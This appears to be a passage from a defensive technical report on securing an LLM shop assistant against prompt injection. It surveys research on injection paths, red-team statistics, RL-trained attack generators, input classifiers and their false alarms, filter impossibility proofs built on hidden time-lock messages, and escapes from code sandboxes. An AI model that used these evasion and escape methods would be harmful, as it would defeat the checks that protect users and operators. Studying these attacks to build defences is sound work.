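Xu and colleagues emphasise that F1 rose from 62.8%, the best result without PRISM, to 81.7% with it, but those two scores come from different models. PRISM raised DeepSeek's score by about 16 points and GPT-5.5's by about 32. PRISM's reported rates with GPT-5.5 imply that it missed 7 of the 110 dangerous combinations and raised 39 false alarms. The paper's error analysis instead reports 17 misses and 17 false alarms, which doesn't match any of the paper's scores for PRISM.

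The labels can't explain the whole gain, because PRISM uses them only to dismiss combinations. That can't help it find more of the dangerous ones, yet GPT-5.5's recall more than doubled. This improvement must come from dividing the question in two, which let GPT-5.5 trace the other model's output through ordinary code without having to predict what that model would do with a value.

Another difficulty is that the labels record what happens to ordinary values, while an attacker picks a value to change what happens. A value the model normally ignores could take control of the output if it contained an injection. In the test, the reviewers judged 4 of the 30 combinations labelled "ignored" to be dangerous. Xu and colleagues say that PRISM never drops a dangerous value if the labels are right, but an attacker has a strong incentive to make them wrong.

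PRISM did get all twelve cases right in a smaller test on OpenClaw, a popular personal AI assistant. The cases were six real flaws, each tested before and after its repair. In one, an attacker's message contained a system command that would reveal the computer's password file. The message was dangerous only if the model turned the command into a tool call, and nobody could have determined from OpenClaw's code alone whether it would.

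Some paths run through more than one call. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds. An attacker's text may reach a sink in reworded form. It may affect a decision without any of its content surviving, as when a seller's remark leads the assistant to send an email instead of displaying an answer. Or it may stay in the assistant's memory and affect a conversation days later.

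Their tool, NeuroTaint, looks for all three in an assistant's logs. To detect influence on a decision, it removes the suspicious text and checks whether the assistant would still have taken the action. It achieved an F1 of 0.928 on 400 scenarios, compared with 0.522 for FIDES, an earlier system. The researchers designed the scenarios around the same three kinds of path as the tool, which probably raised its score. Because NeuroTaint works on logs, it can help explain a leak afterward but doesn't stop one.

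The shop's developers could avoid this analysis by assuming that any text in a prompt can influence anything the model outputs. The list of paths would then be short, because every source would lead to every sink. The list is open-ended only if the developers want to know which paths an attacker can really use.

### Effects that nobody planned

Developers can list the places where an application does something sensitive. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) presents AgentSecGraph, a program that searches source code for such operations, including running commands or code, reading and writing files, using the network, controlling a browser, querying databases, accessing passwords and calling external tools. It found 23,866 candidate operations in 65 of 67 open-source repositories for AI agents, an average of about 360 per repository. The whole analysis took 51 minutes on a laptop.

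Perhaps very few of these candidates are vulnerabilities. Cui describes three tools that each run a system command. The first takes the command from the agent's input. The second replaces that input with a fixed command, so an attacker can't affect it, and the third checks the input against a list of permitted commands. AgentSecGraph found evidence that outside input might influence 41% of the candidates, and signs of some protection around 13%. Cui reproduced 22 sensitive behaviours. One was a confirmed vulnerability, another was awaiting disclosure, and the other 20 didn't count as vulnerabilities because of existing protections or limits on use.

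An inventory like this shows the shop where to look, but it is least informative about generated code. The order assistant's source code contains one line that runs whatever program the model has written. AgentSecGraph would list that line as one operation, but it can't list the programs, because they don't exist until customers ask their questions.

Fixed tools can also combine in unexpected ways. An assistant with five tools that makes up to four calls in a row has 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 780 possible sequences, even ignoring what each call contains. Some sequences are harmful even though each step is normal. Customers often ask the assistant to read their orders or send an email, but reading one customer's orders and then emailing them to a seller is a breach.

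The number of possible programs is unlimited, but each can affect only the data and services it can reach. The shop can list those, so the assistant's permissions are a better guide to the worst case than any list of attacks.

### Behaviour that changes after testing

A model normally picks each token at random from a set of likely ones. Given the same prompt twice, it may write a safe program the first time and an unsafe one the second. The text around a customer's question also changes, because every day sellers add remarks that no tester has seen.

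The model itself changes too, when the operator switches to a cheaper one or the provider retires an old version. While choosing their OpenClaw cases, Xu and colleagues tried to reproduce every prompt-injection flaw that OpenClaw's developers had marked as closed, testing each on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Only six still worked. The researchers credit the newer models' safety training with stopping the rest, apparently even where the faulty code was still in place. A user who connected the same old version of OpenClaw to a weaker model might be exposed to those attacks again.

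An injection flaw on the order page stays until someone changes the software, and after a proper repair it returns only if someone changes the software again. The assistant's developers can't rely on a flaw staying or a repair lasting, so they would have to repeat their tests for every new model.

### What a passed test proves

When developers can't list the attacks, they can at least try some. In red teaming, people or programs attack an application in order to find its weaknesses before someone else does. Suppose the shop's red team tries 300 injections on the order assistant and all of them fail. If each attempt has an unknown chance p of success, the probability of 300 failures in a row is

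(1 − p)³⁰⁰

This falls to 5% when p is 0.99%. At the usual 95% level of confidence, then, the test rules out success rates above about 1%, but not a rate just below it. If the true rate were 1%, an attacker with 500 independent attempts would succeed at least once with probability

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

To lower the limit to one in 100,000, the red team would need roughly 300,000 attempts without success. The order page needs far fewer tests, because a tester can try one input of each kind and the database will treat other inputs of that kind the same way.

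The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent and that the red team's attacks are a fair sample of those the shop will face. The results for Claude Opus 4.6 showed that attempts are not fully independent, so 500 attempts may achieve less than the formula predicts. The second assumption is more dangerous, because attackers choose their attacks after seeing what fails.

*PISmith* (2026) describes an attack tool that trains a language model to write injections by rewarding it when they work. Every fixed attack in the test failed against GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, but the tool reached a success rate of 95%. Anyone who had run only the fixed attacks would have concluded the model was safe.

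### Red teams that keep finding the same attack

A large number of attacks may also contain little variety. Zorz (2026) describes AI agents that were easier to hijack after training on a larger collection of attacks. The article, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, appeared on the security news site Help Net Security and is based on the study *PIPETTE*, by He, Wang and colleagues (2026).

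He and colleagues compared PISmith with a similar tool, RL-Hammer, by running both against two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 560 practice tasks. On Qwen, PISmith succeeded at least once on 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and collected 4,282. They then trained fresh copies of each model to resist one collection or the other. They used two training methods: reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, and imitation of correct behaviour.

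They tested the trained models against three kinds of attack that the training hadn't included, using 40 tasks from a different benchmark. The table shows how many tasks the most successful attack hijacked.

| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
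| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 |

PISmith's larger collection led to the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons. But only the first difference is large, and chance could easily explain the others. The two Llama comparisons are also weak evidence about the effect of collection size, because PISmith's collection for Llama was only 7% larger than RL-Hammer's (1,783 attacks against 1,671). The results do support the researchers' more cautious conclusion that a tool that finds more successful attacks doesn't necessarily produce a better defence.

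They explain that both tools find a trick that works, such as pretending the user's task is already finished, and then keep reusing it. The tools have safeguards meant to encourage variety, but these reward differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that it could satisfy such a safeguard by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

To test the explanation, He and colleagues had a language model extract the strategies from each collection and grade how well they accounted for a set of unseen attacks, on a scale from 0 to 1. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen and 0.35 on Llama. PISmith's score levelled off or gradually fell after the early stages. The researchers then built their own attack tool, trained with an extra reward for successful attacks that known strategies don't explain. It scored about 0.60 on Qwen and 0.77 on Llama. The scores depend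 on a model's judgement, but they fit the idea that the older tools had stopped finding new strategies.

Training against the more varied attacks reduced the average success rate of standard attacks to less than 0.5%, according to Zorz. But attackers who could revise their injections about 250 times still hijacked up to 10% of the 40 tasks. The researchers had deliberately chosen difficult tasks, in which simple attacks had already beaten an unprotected model.

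The study covers two automated tools and small models, so it isn't evidence that human red teams or the large AI companies repeat themselves in the same way. It does show why the shop should check what its 300 failed injections were. If most were rewordings of one trick, the 1% limit applies to that trick, and the shop has learned almost nothing about other tricks.

### How much harm has anyone recorded?

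With so many possible attacks, one might expect a long record of people harmed by prompt injection. The best available data don't contain one.

OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its list of the ten main risks for language-model applications in August. Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement. According to ReversingLabs, the project also collected 7,714 incidents for this edition from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm from AI. Of these, 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The practitioners' vote counted for about 75% of the ranking and the incidents for about 25%, according to Cyber Security News.

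OWASP again ranked prompt injection as the top risk. It would not have made the top ten if OWASP had ranked risks by incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP explains, "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database".

That may be true, but the incident count isn't enough to confirm it. The count would also be low if attackers rarely tried prompt injection or had easier ways to get what they wanted. Invicti, a company that sells security software, treats the low count as a sign that defences are working, but the count alone doesn't show that. To find out whether they are, OWASP would need to know how many attacks people attempted and how many the defences stopped.

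Damianakis and Psounis cite two measurements of injection attempts. A scan of 1.2 billion web addresses found more than 12,000 injections, about one in every 100,000 addresses, and Google measured a 32% rise in malicious injections on the web between November 2025 and February 2026. Neither measurement covers how often an injection reached an assistant that could act on it, or whether anyone lost anything.

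Incident records may miss some injections. If a seller's remark made the order assistant email a buyer's history, the shop might report a leak of personal data without knowing the cause. OWASP puts such leaks in a separate category, sensitive information disclosure, which ranks second. Excessive agency, another OWASP category, rose from sixth place to third. For both categories, the incidents broadly agree with the practitioners' vote. Vulnerability databases are also unlikely to include an assistant that one shop built for itself.

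For now, prompt injection ranks first mostly because of what experts think it could do, and the recorded harm is modest. That record is a reason to doubt claims that such attacks are already a leading cause of loss, but it is a poor basis for predicting what will happen to a particular shop, because the damage depends on what its assistant can reach. OWASP advises assuming that attackers will eventually get past the model's instructions, and restricting what the model may do and where its output can go.

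## Input filtering: which attacks it stops and which it cannot

An input filter inspects text before it reaches the model and blocks or alters some of it. Developers can add one without changing the model or the rest of the application, which makes it one of the easiest defences to try. The order assistant would need to filter both the customer's question before it enters the first prompt and a program's result before it enters the second. If the shop checked only what customers type, sellers' remarks would bypass the filter.

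### Length and character limits

The simplest filter counts characters. The shop could reject questions longer than 300 characters, which would rule out attacks that depend on a long invented scenario. It could also remove characters that attackers use to disguise words. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026), a set of tests for injection filters, includes attacks with invisible characters and with look-alike letters from other alphabets.

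These rules are exact, so a question of 301 characters never gets through. But length has little to do with harm. A customer can ask for everyone's address in fewer words than the question about pruning tools. Restricting which characters are allowed can also block honest customers, such as someone who writes in Greek.

### Lists of forbidden phrases

A phrase filter searches for wording that often appears in attacks. Shire and Kim built one as a baseline, with patterns for attempts to override instructions, requests to reveal the developers' prompt, role-play and encoded text. On their main test set, it flagged only 3.5% of the attacks and none of the harmless prompts. On a separate set of 1,472 harmless prompts that discussed security or otherwise resembled attacks, it flagged 22.9%, a higher rate than for the actual attacks.

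Other lists catch more attacks, but *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) estimates from three benchmarks that pattern matching can catch at most about 35–45% of subtle indirect injections. David C advises developers to be wary of blocking known bad phrases, because attackers can rephrase an attack in infinitely many ways. The shop could keep adding phrases, but it would also block more customers, such as one who writes "ignore my last message, I meant the loppers".

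### Trained classifiers

A classifier learns from labelled examples of attacks and harmless text. It is usually a small language model that scores each text from 0 to 1, and the filter blocks any text that scores above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless text, so a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold.

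Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, compared fifteen released detectors at the same false-alarm rate. For each test set, Liu adjusted the threshold until a detector wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless texts, then measured how many attacks it caught. There were three test sets:

- AgentDojo simulates an assistant for office work, travel, banking and workplace chat. Liu used 585 harmless and 432 injected tool outputs, meaning the text that tools return to the assistant.
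- τ-bench simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. Liu put the injections into product names, because sellers on a marketplace write those. This set had 1,533 harmless and 584 injected outputs.
- BIPIA consists of emails, tables and answers to programming questions, with 1,200 harmless and 2,435 injected texts.

The table shows three of the detectors. The last column gives false alarms at the detector's default threshold instead of the adjusted one.

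| Detector | Attacks caught, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, τ-bench | Attacks caught, BIPIA | Harmless τ-bench outputs flagged by default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs (2026) | 82.2% | 100% | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| Meta's Prompt Guard 2, larger version (2025) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% | 0% |
| PIGuard (2025) | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% | 11.0% |

PIGuard was the best of the fifteen on BIPIA and one of the worst on AgentDojo. Much of this difference comes from its training data, which included 1,116 complete BIPIA examples. The training data also included 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in product names, but only as short, separate prompts. Training on those instructions didn't help PIGuard detect them when the surrounding text was different. It caught 52.1% of the outputs that contained them and 55.8% of the outputs that contained unfamiliar instructions.

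Horizon-Labs did best on both simulated assistants, although Liu found none of the test attacks in its training data. Its developers had trained it on documents and tool outputs with planted instructions, which are similar in form to the test attacks. The τ-bench results are the most relevant to the order assistant, since a product name written by a seller is much like a seller's remark. The shop should still test a detector on its own order data before relying on a published score.

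False alarms can also stop an assistant from working. PIGuard gave a score of 1.00 to a message that merely confirmed a password change. By default it flagged 29.5% of harmless AgentDojo outputs. Because one task can involve several outputs, this would have interrupted 59.8% of the tasks.

Shire and Kim found false alarms hard to reduce through training. Their best classifier had an F1 of 0.988 on ordinary test prompts, yet it wrongly flagged 31.4% of harmless security-related prompts from public collections. No threshold brought that rate below 10% while keeping F1 at 0.95 or higher. They then added 419 harmless prompts with suspicious wording to the training data. False alarms fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on test prompts they had written in a similar style, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the public prompts.

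Customers of a garden-tool shop rarely discuss prompt injection, so the shop should expect a rate below 31%. But ordinary messages can also contain suspicious words. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports a test of harmless prompts in which a classifier called Granite wrongly flagged 1.8% of those with one suspicious word and 10.6% of those with three. Two other classifiers flagged none, which is encouraging, but the test contained no attacks, so a filter that lets everything through would get the same result.

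Another option is to show a general-purpose model both the customer's request, which most classifiers don't see, and the text, and ask whether the text tries to make the assistant do something else. Liu tried this with two models, which caught between 54% and 78% of the attacks on the simulated assistants at a 1% false-alarm rate. The best classifiers did better and were much smaller.

### Detectors that read a model's internal state

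Language models learn some distinction between instructions and data, even though they don't always act on it. *PIShield* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses this distinction to filter input. It runs the suspect text through a language model, Llama 3.1 8B in most tests, and takes the hidden state of the last token at one layer. A simple classifier then uses that hidden state to estimate whether the text contains an instruction. Zou and colleagues trained the classifier on 10,000 clean texts and 10,000 with an instruction inserted, and chose the layer that gave the best results.

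On its developers' own test sets, which included questions about short passages and long stories, PIShield wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless texts on average and missed 1.4% of attacks. It took about 0.03 seconds per text. The shop could use it even if the assistant's model were closed to outsiders, because the detector can run on a separate open model.

PIShield did much worse in later tests. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested it on documents of thousands of words. Three of PIShield's designers worked on the study. In each attack, the planted text posed as a message from someone with authority, such as a hiring manager. PIShield raised no false alarms, but it missed 13% of the attacks in code reviews, 34% in academic papers, 45% in CVs and 85% in emails.

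Prompt Guard 2, by contrast, missed almost no attacks in the same test but flagged 41% to 95% of the harmless documents, depending on their type. In Liu's test on tool outputs, it had wrongly flagged fewer than 1%. Document length can cause part of such a difference. If a filter checks a document in 20 parts and has an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each part, it will wrongly flag about 18% of harmless documents.

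PIShield also suits only one of the order assistant's two filtering points, the check on sellers' remarks. It looks for instructions, and a customer's question is an instruction, so it would tend to flag every question. A seller's remark shouldn't instruct the assistant, but it may include legitimate instructions for a person, such as "Ring the bell twice when collecting." Such a remark could still trigger the detector, and Zou and colleagues acknowledge that harmless instructions in data may cause false alarms.

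### Menus and typed fields

The shop can avoid judging free text by not accepting any. Suppose it replaces the question box with a form. The customer chooses one of three calculations (total spending, number of orders or number of late deliveries) and one of twelve categories of goods. She then enters two dates, and the application checks that they are valid. The application uses these choices to write the question itself, in one of 36 sentences that the developers have read in advance.

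The customer then supplies only values, as on the order page. Neither a menu choice nor a valid date has room for an instruction, so the customer cannot enter even a newly invented attack.

The sellers need a form too. The shop could let them choose from a list of remarks such as "dispatched late" or "sent in two parcels". It would also have to look for other seller text that a program might print, including product names, because one remaining free-text field is enough for an indirect injection.

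In return, the shop gives up free-form questions. With only 36 possible questions, the developers could write every database query in advance and not use generated code at all. The other kinds of filter allow free-form questions, so they have to estimate which ones are hostile.

### Why most alarms are false

When attacks are rare, even a filter with good test results produces mostly false alarms. Suppose the order assistant receives a million messages in a year and 100 of them are hostile. The filter catches 90% of the hostile messages and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

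- Real alarms: 90% of 100 = 90
- False alarms: 1% of 999,900 = 9,999
- Share of alarms that are real: 90 ÷ 10,089 ≈ 0.9%

If the filter blocks every flagged message, it rejects 9,999 harmless messages to stop 90 hostile ones, and ten attacks still get through. Reviewing each alarm for one minute would take an employee 168 hours. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.009%, or one harmless message in 11,000.

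Published tests also show that most alarms are false when attacks are rare. With Shire and Kim's best classifier, 89% of alarms are real when one prompt in ten is an attack, but only 7% are real when one in a thousand is. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) covers detectors that look for assistants an attacker has already taken over. One of them produced 12.2 false alerts for every real one when 2% of cases were attacks.

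*PromptShield* (2025) argues for this reason that developers should judge detectors at very low false-alarm rates. Its example is PromptGuard, an earlier detector that caught 22.8% of attacks and wrongly flagged 3% of harmless texts. At those rates, the shop would get about 30,000 false alarms and catch about 23 attacks.

A small test set can't show that a filter's false-alarm rate is as low as the shop needs. Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of the 1,533 harmless outputs from τ-bench, but this rules out only rates above about 0.2%, or 2,000 false alarms per million messages. The red team's 300 failed injections have the same kind of limit. The shop could get a better estimate by running the filter on its past messages.

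The application can also reduce the harm from false alarms. If the filter flags a customer's question, the application could offer the form with menus instead of refusing to answer. If the filter flags a seller's remark, the application could leave the remark out of the prompt and show it to the buyer separately as plain text, so the buyer loses very little if the alarm is false.

### Attackers who adapt

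Shire and Kim and Liu both used fixed attacks, so their detection rates would probably be lower against attackers who study the filter. An adaptive attacker knows of a defence and keeps changing the input until it gets through. According to Liu, *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, shows that published defences which do well against fixed attacks fail against adaptive ones.

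Zou and colleagues tested their PIShield detector against adaptive attacks, assuming an attacker with full access to it. They used an automatic search to find text that would both fool the detector and control the model. After 100 rounds of search, PIShield still missed no more than 2% of attacks on any of four test sets. They suggest the two aims conflict, because text that controls the model more strongly is also easier to detect.

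The *LongPIBench* results make that explanation less convincing, because handwritten messages got past PIShield without any search. The two results don't contradict each other, since the documents and attacks were different, but resisting one search method doesn't mean a filter can resist every attacker. A person might try a new idea that a search making small changes to the old text would never find.

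Repeated attempts help an attacker get past a filter, just as they do against a model. Someone who makes 20 independent attempts has an 88% chance of getting at least one past a filter that catches 90% of attacks, although that message must still work on the model. Many detectors are also free to download, so an attacker who knows which one the shop uses can test messages on their own copy and send only one that gets through.

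### Text that is hostile only in context

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that filters usually don't catch fully developed attacks, which increasingly resemble the tricks fraudsters play on people. One attack from 2025, written as a routine work email about a company restructuring, succeeded in half of the trials. OpenAI compares recognising such text to recognising a lie, often without the necessary context.

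A seller may tell the application that a buyer has changed her email address. A false claim like this can be worded exactly like a true one, so a filter that examines only the message must treat both alike and will be wrong about one of them. A larger filter or more training examples can't change that. To check the claim, the application has to look up the address in the buyer's account or ask her.

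Requests can be just as ambiguous. The one for last month's buyers is harmless from the warehouse manager but not from a customer. The application records who has signed in, so the shop could pass that information to the filter, but it would be simpler to check the person's permissions directly.

### Judging text by its meaning

Two theoretical results concern filters that judge what a text would cause a model to do. In the one by Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, a filter is a function

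f(x) = x if x is in P, and x′ otherwise

where x is the text, P is the set of permitted texts and x′ is a permitted replacement, such as a refusal. If P contains all texts of eight digits, a program can easily apply the rule. Glukhov and colleagues are interested in rules about meaning, for example that a text must not describe a program that does harm.

No filter can correctly decide, for every program, whether it will ever print another customer's address. The problem is undecidable, which follows from Rice's theorem, a classical result about computer programs. Suppose a perfect checker existed. Someone could take any program A and write a new one that runs A with its output hidden, then prints an address after A finishes. The checker's verdict on the new program would reveal whether A ever finishes. Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine this for every program, so the perfect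 checker can't exist.

An input filter cannot always determine what a prompt will produce. The prompt can contain a program, or directions that amount to one, and sometimes the only way to find out the result is to carry them out.

Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply in practice, because real computers have limited memory and prompts have limited length. But they argue that checking a program's behaviour is still very hard, as the long effort to detect computer viruses has shown. The theorem also doesn't rule out a cautious filter that rejects every program it can't verify, which could be safe but would reject many harmless programs too.

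Glukhov and colleagues' other argument applies to any filter, even one that judges each message perfectly. An attacker can ask for several permitted things in separate conversations and combine the answers into something forbidden. The researchers call this a mosaic prompt. In their example, a user obtains harmless functions one at a time and assembles them into ransomware, a program that locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

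The order assistant could leak information in a similar way if the shop let it answer questions about overall sales. A customer might ask how many chainsaws the shop sold in her village last week and, in another conversation, which day it delivered there. Neither answer names anyone, but together they could tell her which neighbour bought one. If the assistant could read only her own orders, she could not combine its answers to find out what a neighbour bought.

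Glukhov and colleagues also consider restricting input to a list approved in advance. They conclude that this reduces the risk but makes the model less useful, the same trade-off as with the shop's menus.

### Messages that a fast filter cannot read

A filter normally has to use much less computing power than the model it protects. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that this difference can be enough to defeat the filter. Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve, however many computers work on them at once.

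The best-known puzzle asks for

s = r^(2^t) mod n

which is the remainder when r, raised to the power 2^t, is divided by n. The number n is the product of two secret primes, p and q. Without them, the only known way to find s is to start with r and square it t times in a row, keeping only the remainder each time. Whoever created the puzzle knows p and q and can take a shortcut, replacing 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

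For example, let p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, so that n = 77. The slow method takes ten squarings and gives 16. The shortcut divides 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by 60, which leaves a remainder of 4, and 2⁴ is also 16. Real puzzles use enormous primes and a very large t.

The proof constructs an attacker and a model that work together as follows:

1. The attacker encrypts a hostile request, using the solution of a puzzle as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random digits.
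2. A program that writes innocent messages needs random choices to vary its wording. The attacker feeds it those digits instead, and it produces an innocent-looking message.
3. The filter reads the message. Messages of this kind are practically indistinguishable from ordinary ones unless someone solves the puzzle, and the filter doesn't have time to do so.
4. The model works out which digits produced the wording, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out.

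The theorem states that if time-lock puzzles exist, then for any sufficiently varied source of innocent messages, some model has hostile prompts that no filter significantly faster than the model can tell from innocent ones. In a stronger version, the model and the attacker share a secret key, and even filters with much more computing time fail.

The model in the proof is contrived, as Ball and colleagues concede. It has a built-in procedure for finding and solving hidden puzzles, and the proof gives no reason to think that the order assistant's model has one. They reply that weaknesses that first seemed artificial have led to real attacks. In 2016 thieves took more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain by exploiting a flaw that people had considered a theoretical curiosity.

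The shop could also avoid the theorem's limit by using a filter as powerful as the model. Ball and colleagues object that the shop might as well use that filter in place of the model, and that someone would have to make sure the filter was trustworthy. But the filter doesn't need access to the order table or the email account, so an attacker who fools it gets one message through to the model, which is much less than they would gain by fooling the assistant.

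Glukhov and colleagues show that no filter can be right about every possible text, and Ball and colleagues show that fast filters can't protect some models. Neither result shows how often filters fail in practice, and a filter on an ordinary model may still stop most of the attacks that people actually send.

### What the shop gains from a filter

For the order assistant, a filter is most useful against known attacks and careless attackers. Many people will try attacks they copied from a website, and a classifier trained on similar text can block most of them before they reach the model, where some would succeed.

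Alarms can also reveal an attack early. David C expects that attackers will usually have to refine their attempts, and recommends logging enough to notice the failures, including failed tool calls. When 99% of alarms are false, a single alarm is weak evidence of an attack, but several from the same account are stronger evidence. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, an honest customer who sends 20 has about a one in 1,000 chance of triggering three or more alarms. Her chance is higher if she often uses words that trigger the filter, so the shop should have someone read the messages before closing her account.

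Sellers are easier to watch than customers. If a seller puts the same flagged remark on 200 orders, the database holds 200 copies, and an employee can read the remark once and decide how to handle it. But if a seller practises against a copy of the filter and then writes a single remark that passes, the shop gets no such warning.

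## Sandboxing generated code: what it contains and what it leaves open

A remark that gets past the filter may lead the order assistant's model to write a harmful program, and no checker can work out in every case what a program will do. A sandbox doesn't need to, because it limits which files, networks and resources a program can reach while it runs. The limits are the same for a program that adds up prices and one that looks for passwords. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns developers that generated code can use any files, credentials and network connections in its environment.

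Such limits are possible because a program can't open a file or a network connection by itself. It has to make a system call to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Most sandboxes either restrict these calls or have something other than the server's own kernel handle them.

### Restrictions inside the language

The simplest sandbox restricts Python itself. The application removes the functions that open files or run commands, or rejects any program that mentions them, and then runs the program normally. This adds almost no overhead and no start-up time. But Python's parts are closely connected, so a program can often reach a removed function through another part of the language that the developers overlooked.

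Harang (2024), in *Practical LLM Security*, describes a case from the chip maker NVIDIA. An application answered questions about a table of data by having a model write programs in a limited subset of Python, much as the order assistant does. The limits left an indirect route to the module that controls the operating system, and testers used it to run commands on the server. The short-term remedy was to block the release. The longer-term one was a hardened sandbox that exists only briefly, so that a successful attacker gains very little: "Enjoy your shell. With no external network. For the next 30 seconds." (A shell is a command line.)

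Sandboxes that rely on language restrictions have repeatedly needed security fixes. Python's developers disabled Python's restricted mode in 2003 because they knew of holes they couldn't readily fix. Twenty years later, Liu and colleagues found gaps in the few frameworks that restricted generated code. A team that relies on language restrictions alone should expect to keep repairing them.

WebAssembly is a compact instruction format first made for web browsers. A program in this format has no access to files or the network unless the surrounding application gives it a function for that. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey of tools that write software from plain-language requests, describes WebAssembly engines as deterministic and memory-safe environments for untrusted code. The drawback is compatibility, because the order assistant would need Python and many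 of the packages its programs use to be compiled to WebAssembly.

### Process limits and containers

An operating system can also restrict a single running program, or process, together with every process it starts. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents a tool that does this on Linux without administrator rights. Before the program starts, the tool gives the kernel fixed rules, such as which folders the program may read. A separate supervisor makes the decisions that have to wait until the program is running, such as whether to allow a connection to a particular address. The tool limits memory by counting what the program requests, and Wang and Zheng concede that the kernel's own resource controls are stronger against a program trying to exhaust the machine.

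A container combines several such restrictions. It gives a program its own view of files, processes and network connections, and the operator can cap the program's memory and processor use. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), Docker containers are the most common way to isolate code that AI agents write. How much they restrict depends on the settings. The example of a hardened container in Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* has a read-only disk, a temporary folder that disappears when the container stops, no network, 2 GB of memory, two processors and at most 100 processes.

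All containers on a server share its kernel, so a flaw in how the kernel handles one system call may let a program escape its container. gVisor's *Security Model* gives the example of Dirty Cow, a flaw that let an ordinary program take control of memory belonging to the system. Blocking more system calls exposes fewer flaws but breaks more software. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) reports that a trivial Linux program needs 15 different system calls, while a typical Ubuntu Linux installation needs 224. Docker blocks about 44 system calls by default.

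### Sandboxes with a kernel of their own

gVisor, which came from Google, puts a second kernel between the program and the real one. If a program asks for its process number, for example, gVisor looks up the answer in its own table and the server's kernel isn't involved. gVisor does make some calls to the real kernel, but only from a short list, and it never passes on the program's own. To escape, an attacker would have to exploit flaws in both kernels, and gVisor's documentation points out that the two share no code.

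The extra kernel slows some programs much more than others. Pure calculation runs at full speed, simple system calls take about twice as long, and constantly opening and closing files can take 10 to 200 times as long, according to Anthropic's guide. The order assistant's programs mostly calculate, so the shop would notice the delay mainly when Python loads its packages from many small files. Engineers at the Chinese company Ant tuned gVisor for their own software and reduced the overhead to less than 1% for 70% of applications and less than 3% for another 25%, according to gVisor (2021).

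A virtual machine goes further and imitates a whole computer, which runs its own complete kernel. A program that takes over this kernel is still inside the virtual machine. Amazon first used containers to separate programs belonging to the same customer, then built Firecracker to run customers' code in very small virtual machines. Agache and colleagues removed nearly everything that such programs don't need, which left about 50,000 lines of code, compared with more than 1.4 million in QEMU, the software usually used to run virtual machines. A Firecracker machine starts in under 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 MB of memory overhead.

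Even 125 milliseconds was too slow for some of Amazon's requests, so each server keeps a few machines already running. The number it needs is

machines in reserve = new machines per second × seconds to start one

At eight new machines per second this gives 8 × 0.125 = 1. A garden-tool shop would rarely need more than one in reserve.

Virtual machines aren't automatically safer than gVisor. The security of both depends on the quality of the software around them, and neither fully prevents side-channel attacks, in which a program infers another program's data from effects such as processor timing.

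### Strength, start-up time and cost

The table combines Anthropic's ratings of strength and running cost with start-up times from Wang and Zheng.

| Type of sandbox | Isolation strength | Running cost | Start-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process limits (bubblewrap, a Linux tool) | Good | Very low | About 30 ms |
| Container (Docker) | Depends on the settings | Low | About 300 ms |
| gVisor | Excellent if set up correctly | Medium to high | About 200 ms |
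| Virtual machine (Firecracker) | Excellent if set up correctly | High | About 100 ms |

Wang and Zheng report a start-up time of about 6 ms for their own tool. They publish the figures to show its advantage, so the comparison needs some caution. For instance, it looks odd that a container takes longer to start than a virtual machine with a whole kernel. gVisor's *Performance Guide* suggests a reason, as most of the extra time in gVisor's start-up tests came from Docker itself rather than from the isolation.

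Loading Python packages can take much longer than any of this. Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Readie*, started a container with three large packages that the server hadn't stored beforehand. It was ready after 17.4 seconds, 15 of which went on downloading and unpacking. With the packages already on disk, loading just one of them still took between 1 and 2.8 seconds. The researchers then restored a snapshot, a saved copy of a sandbox's memory with the package already loaded, and this took 0.29 to 0.42 seconds. Over 50 snapshots of different sizes, they found that

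restore time ≈ 0.32 s + 0.0031 s × size in MB

A 32 MB snapshot, which is enough in their example for four common data-analysis packages, would take about 0.42 seconds.

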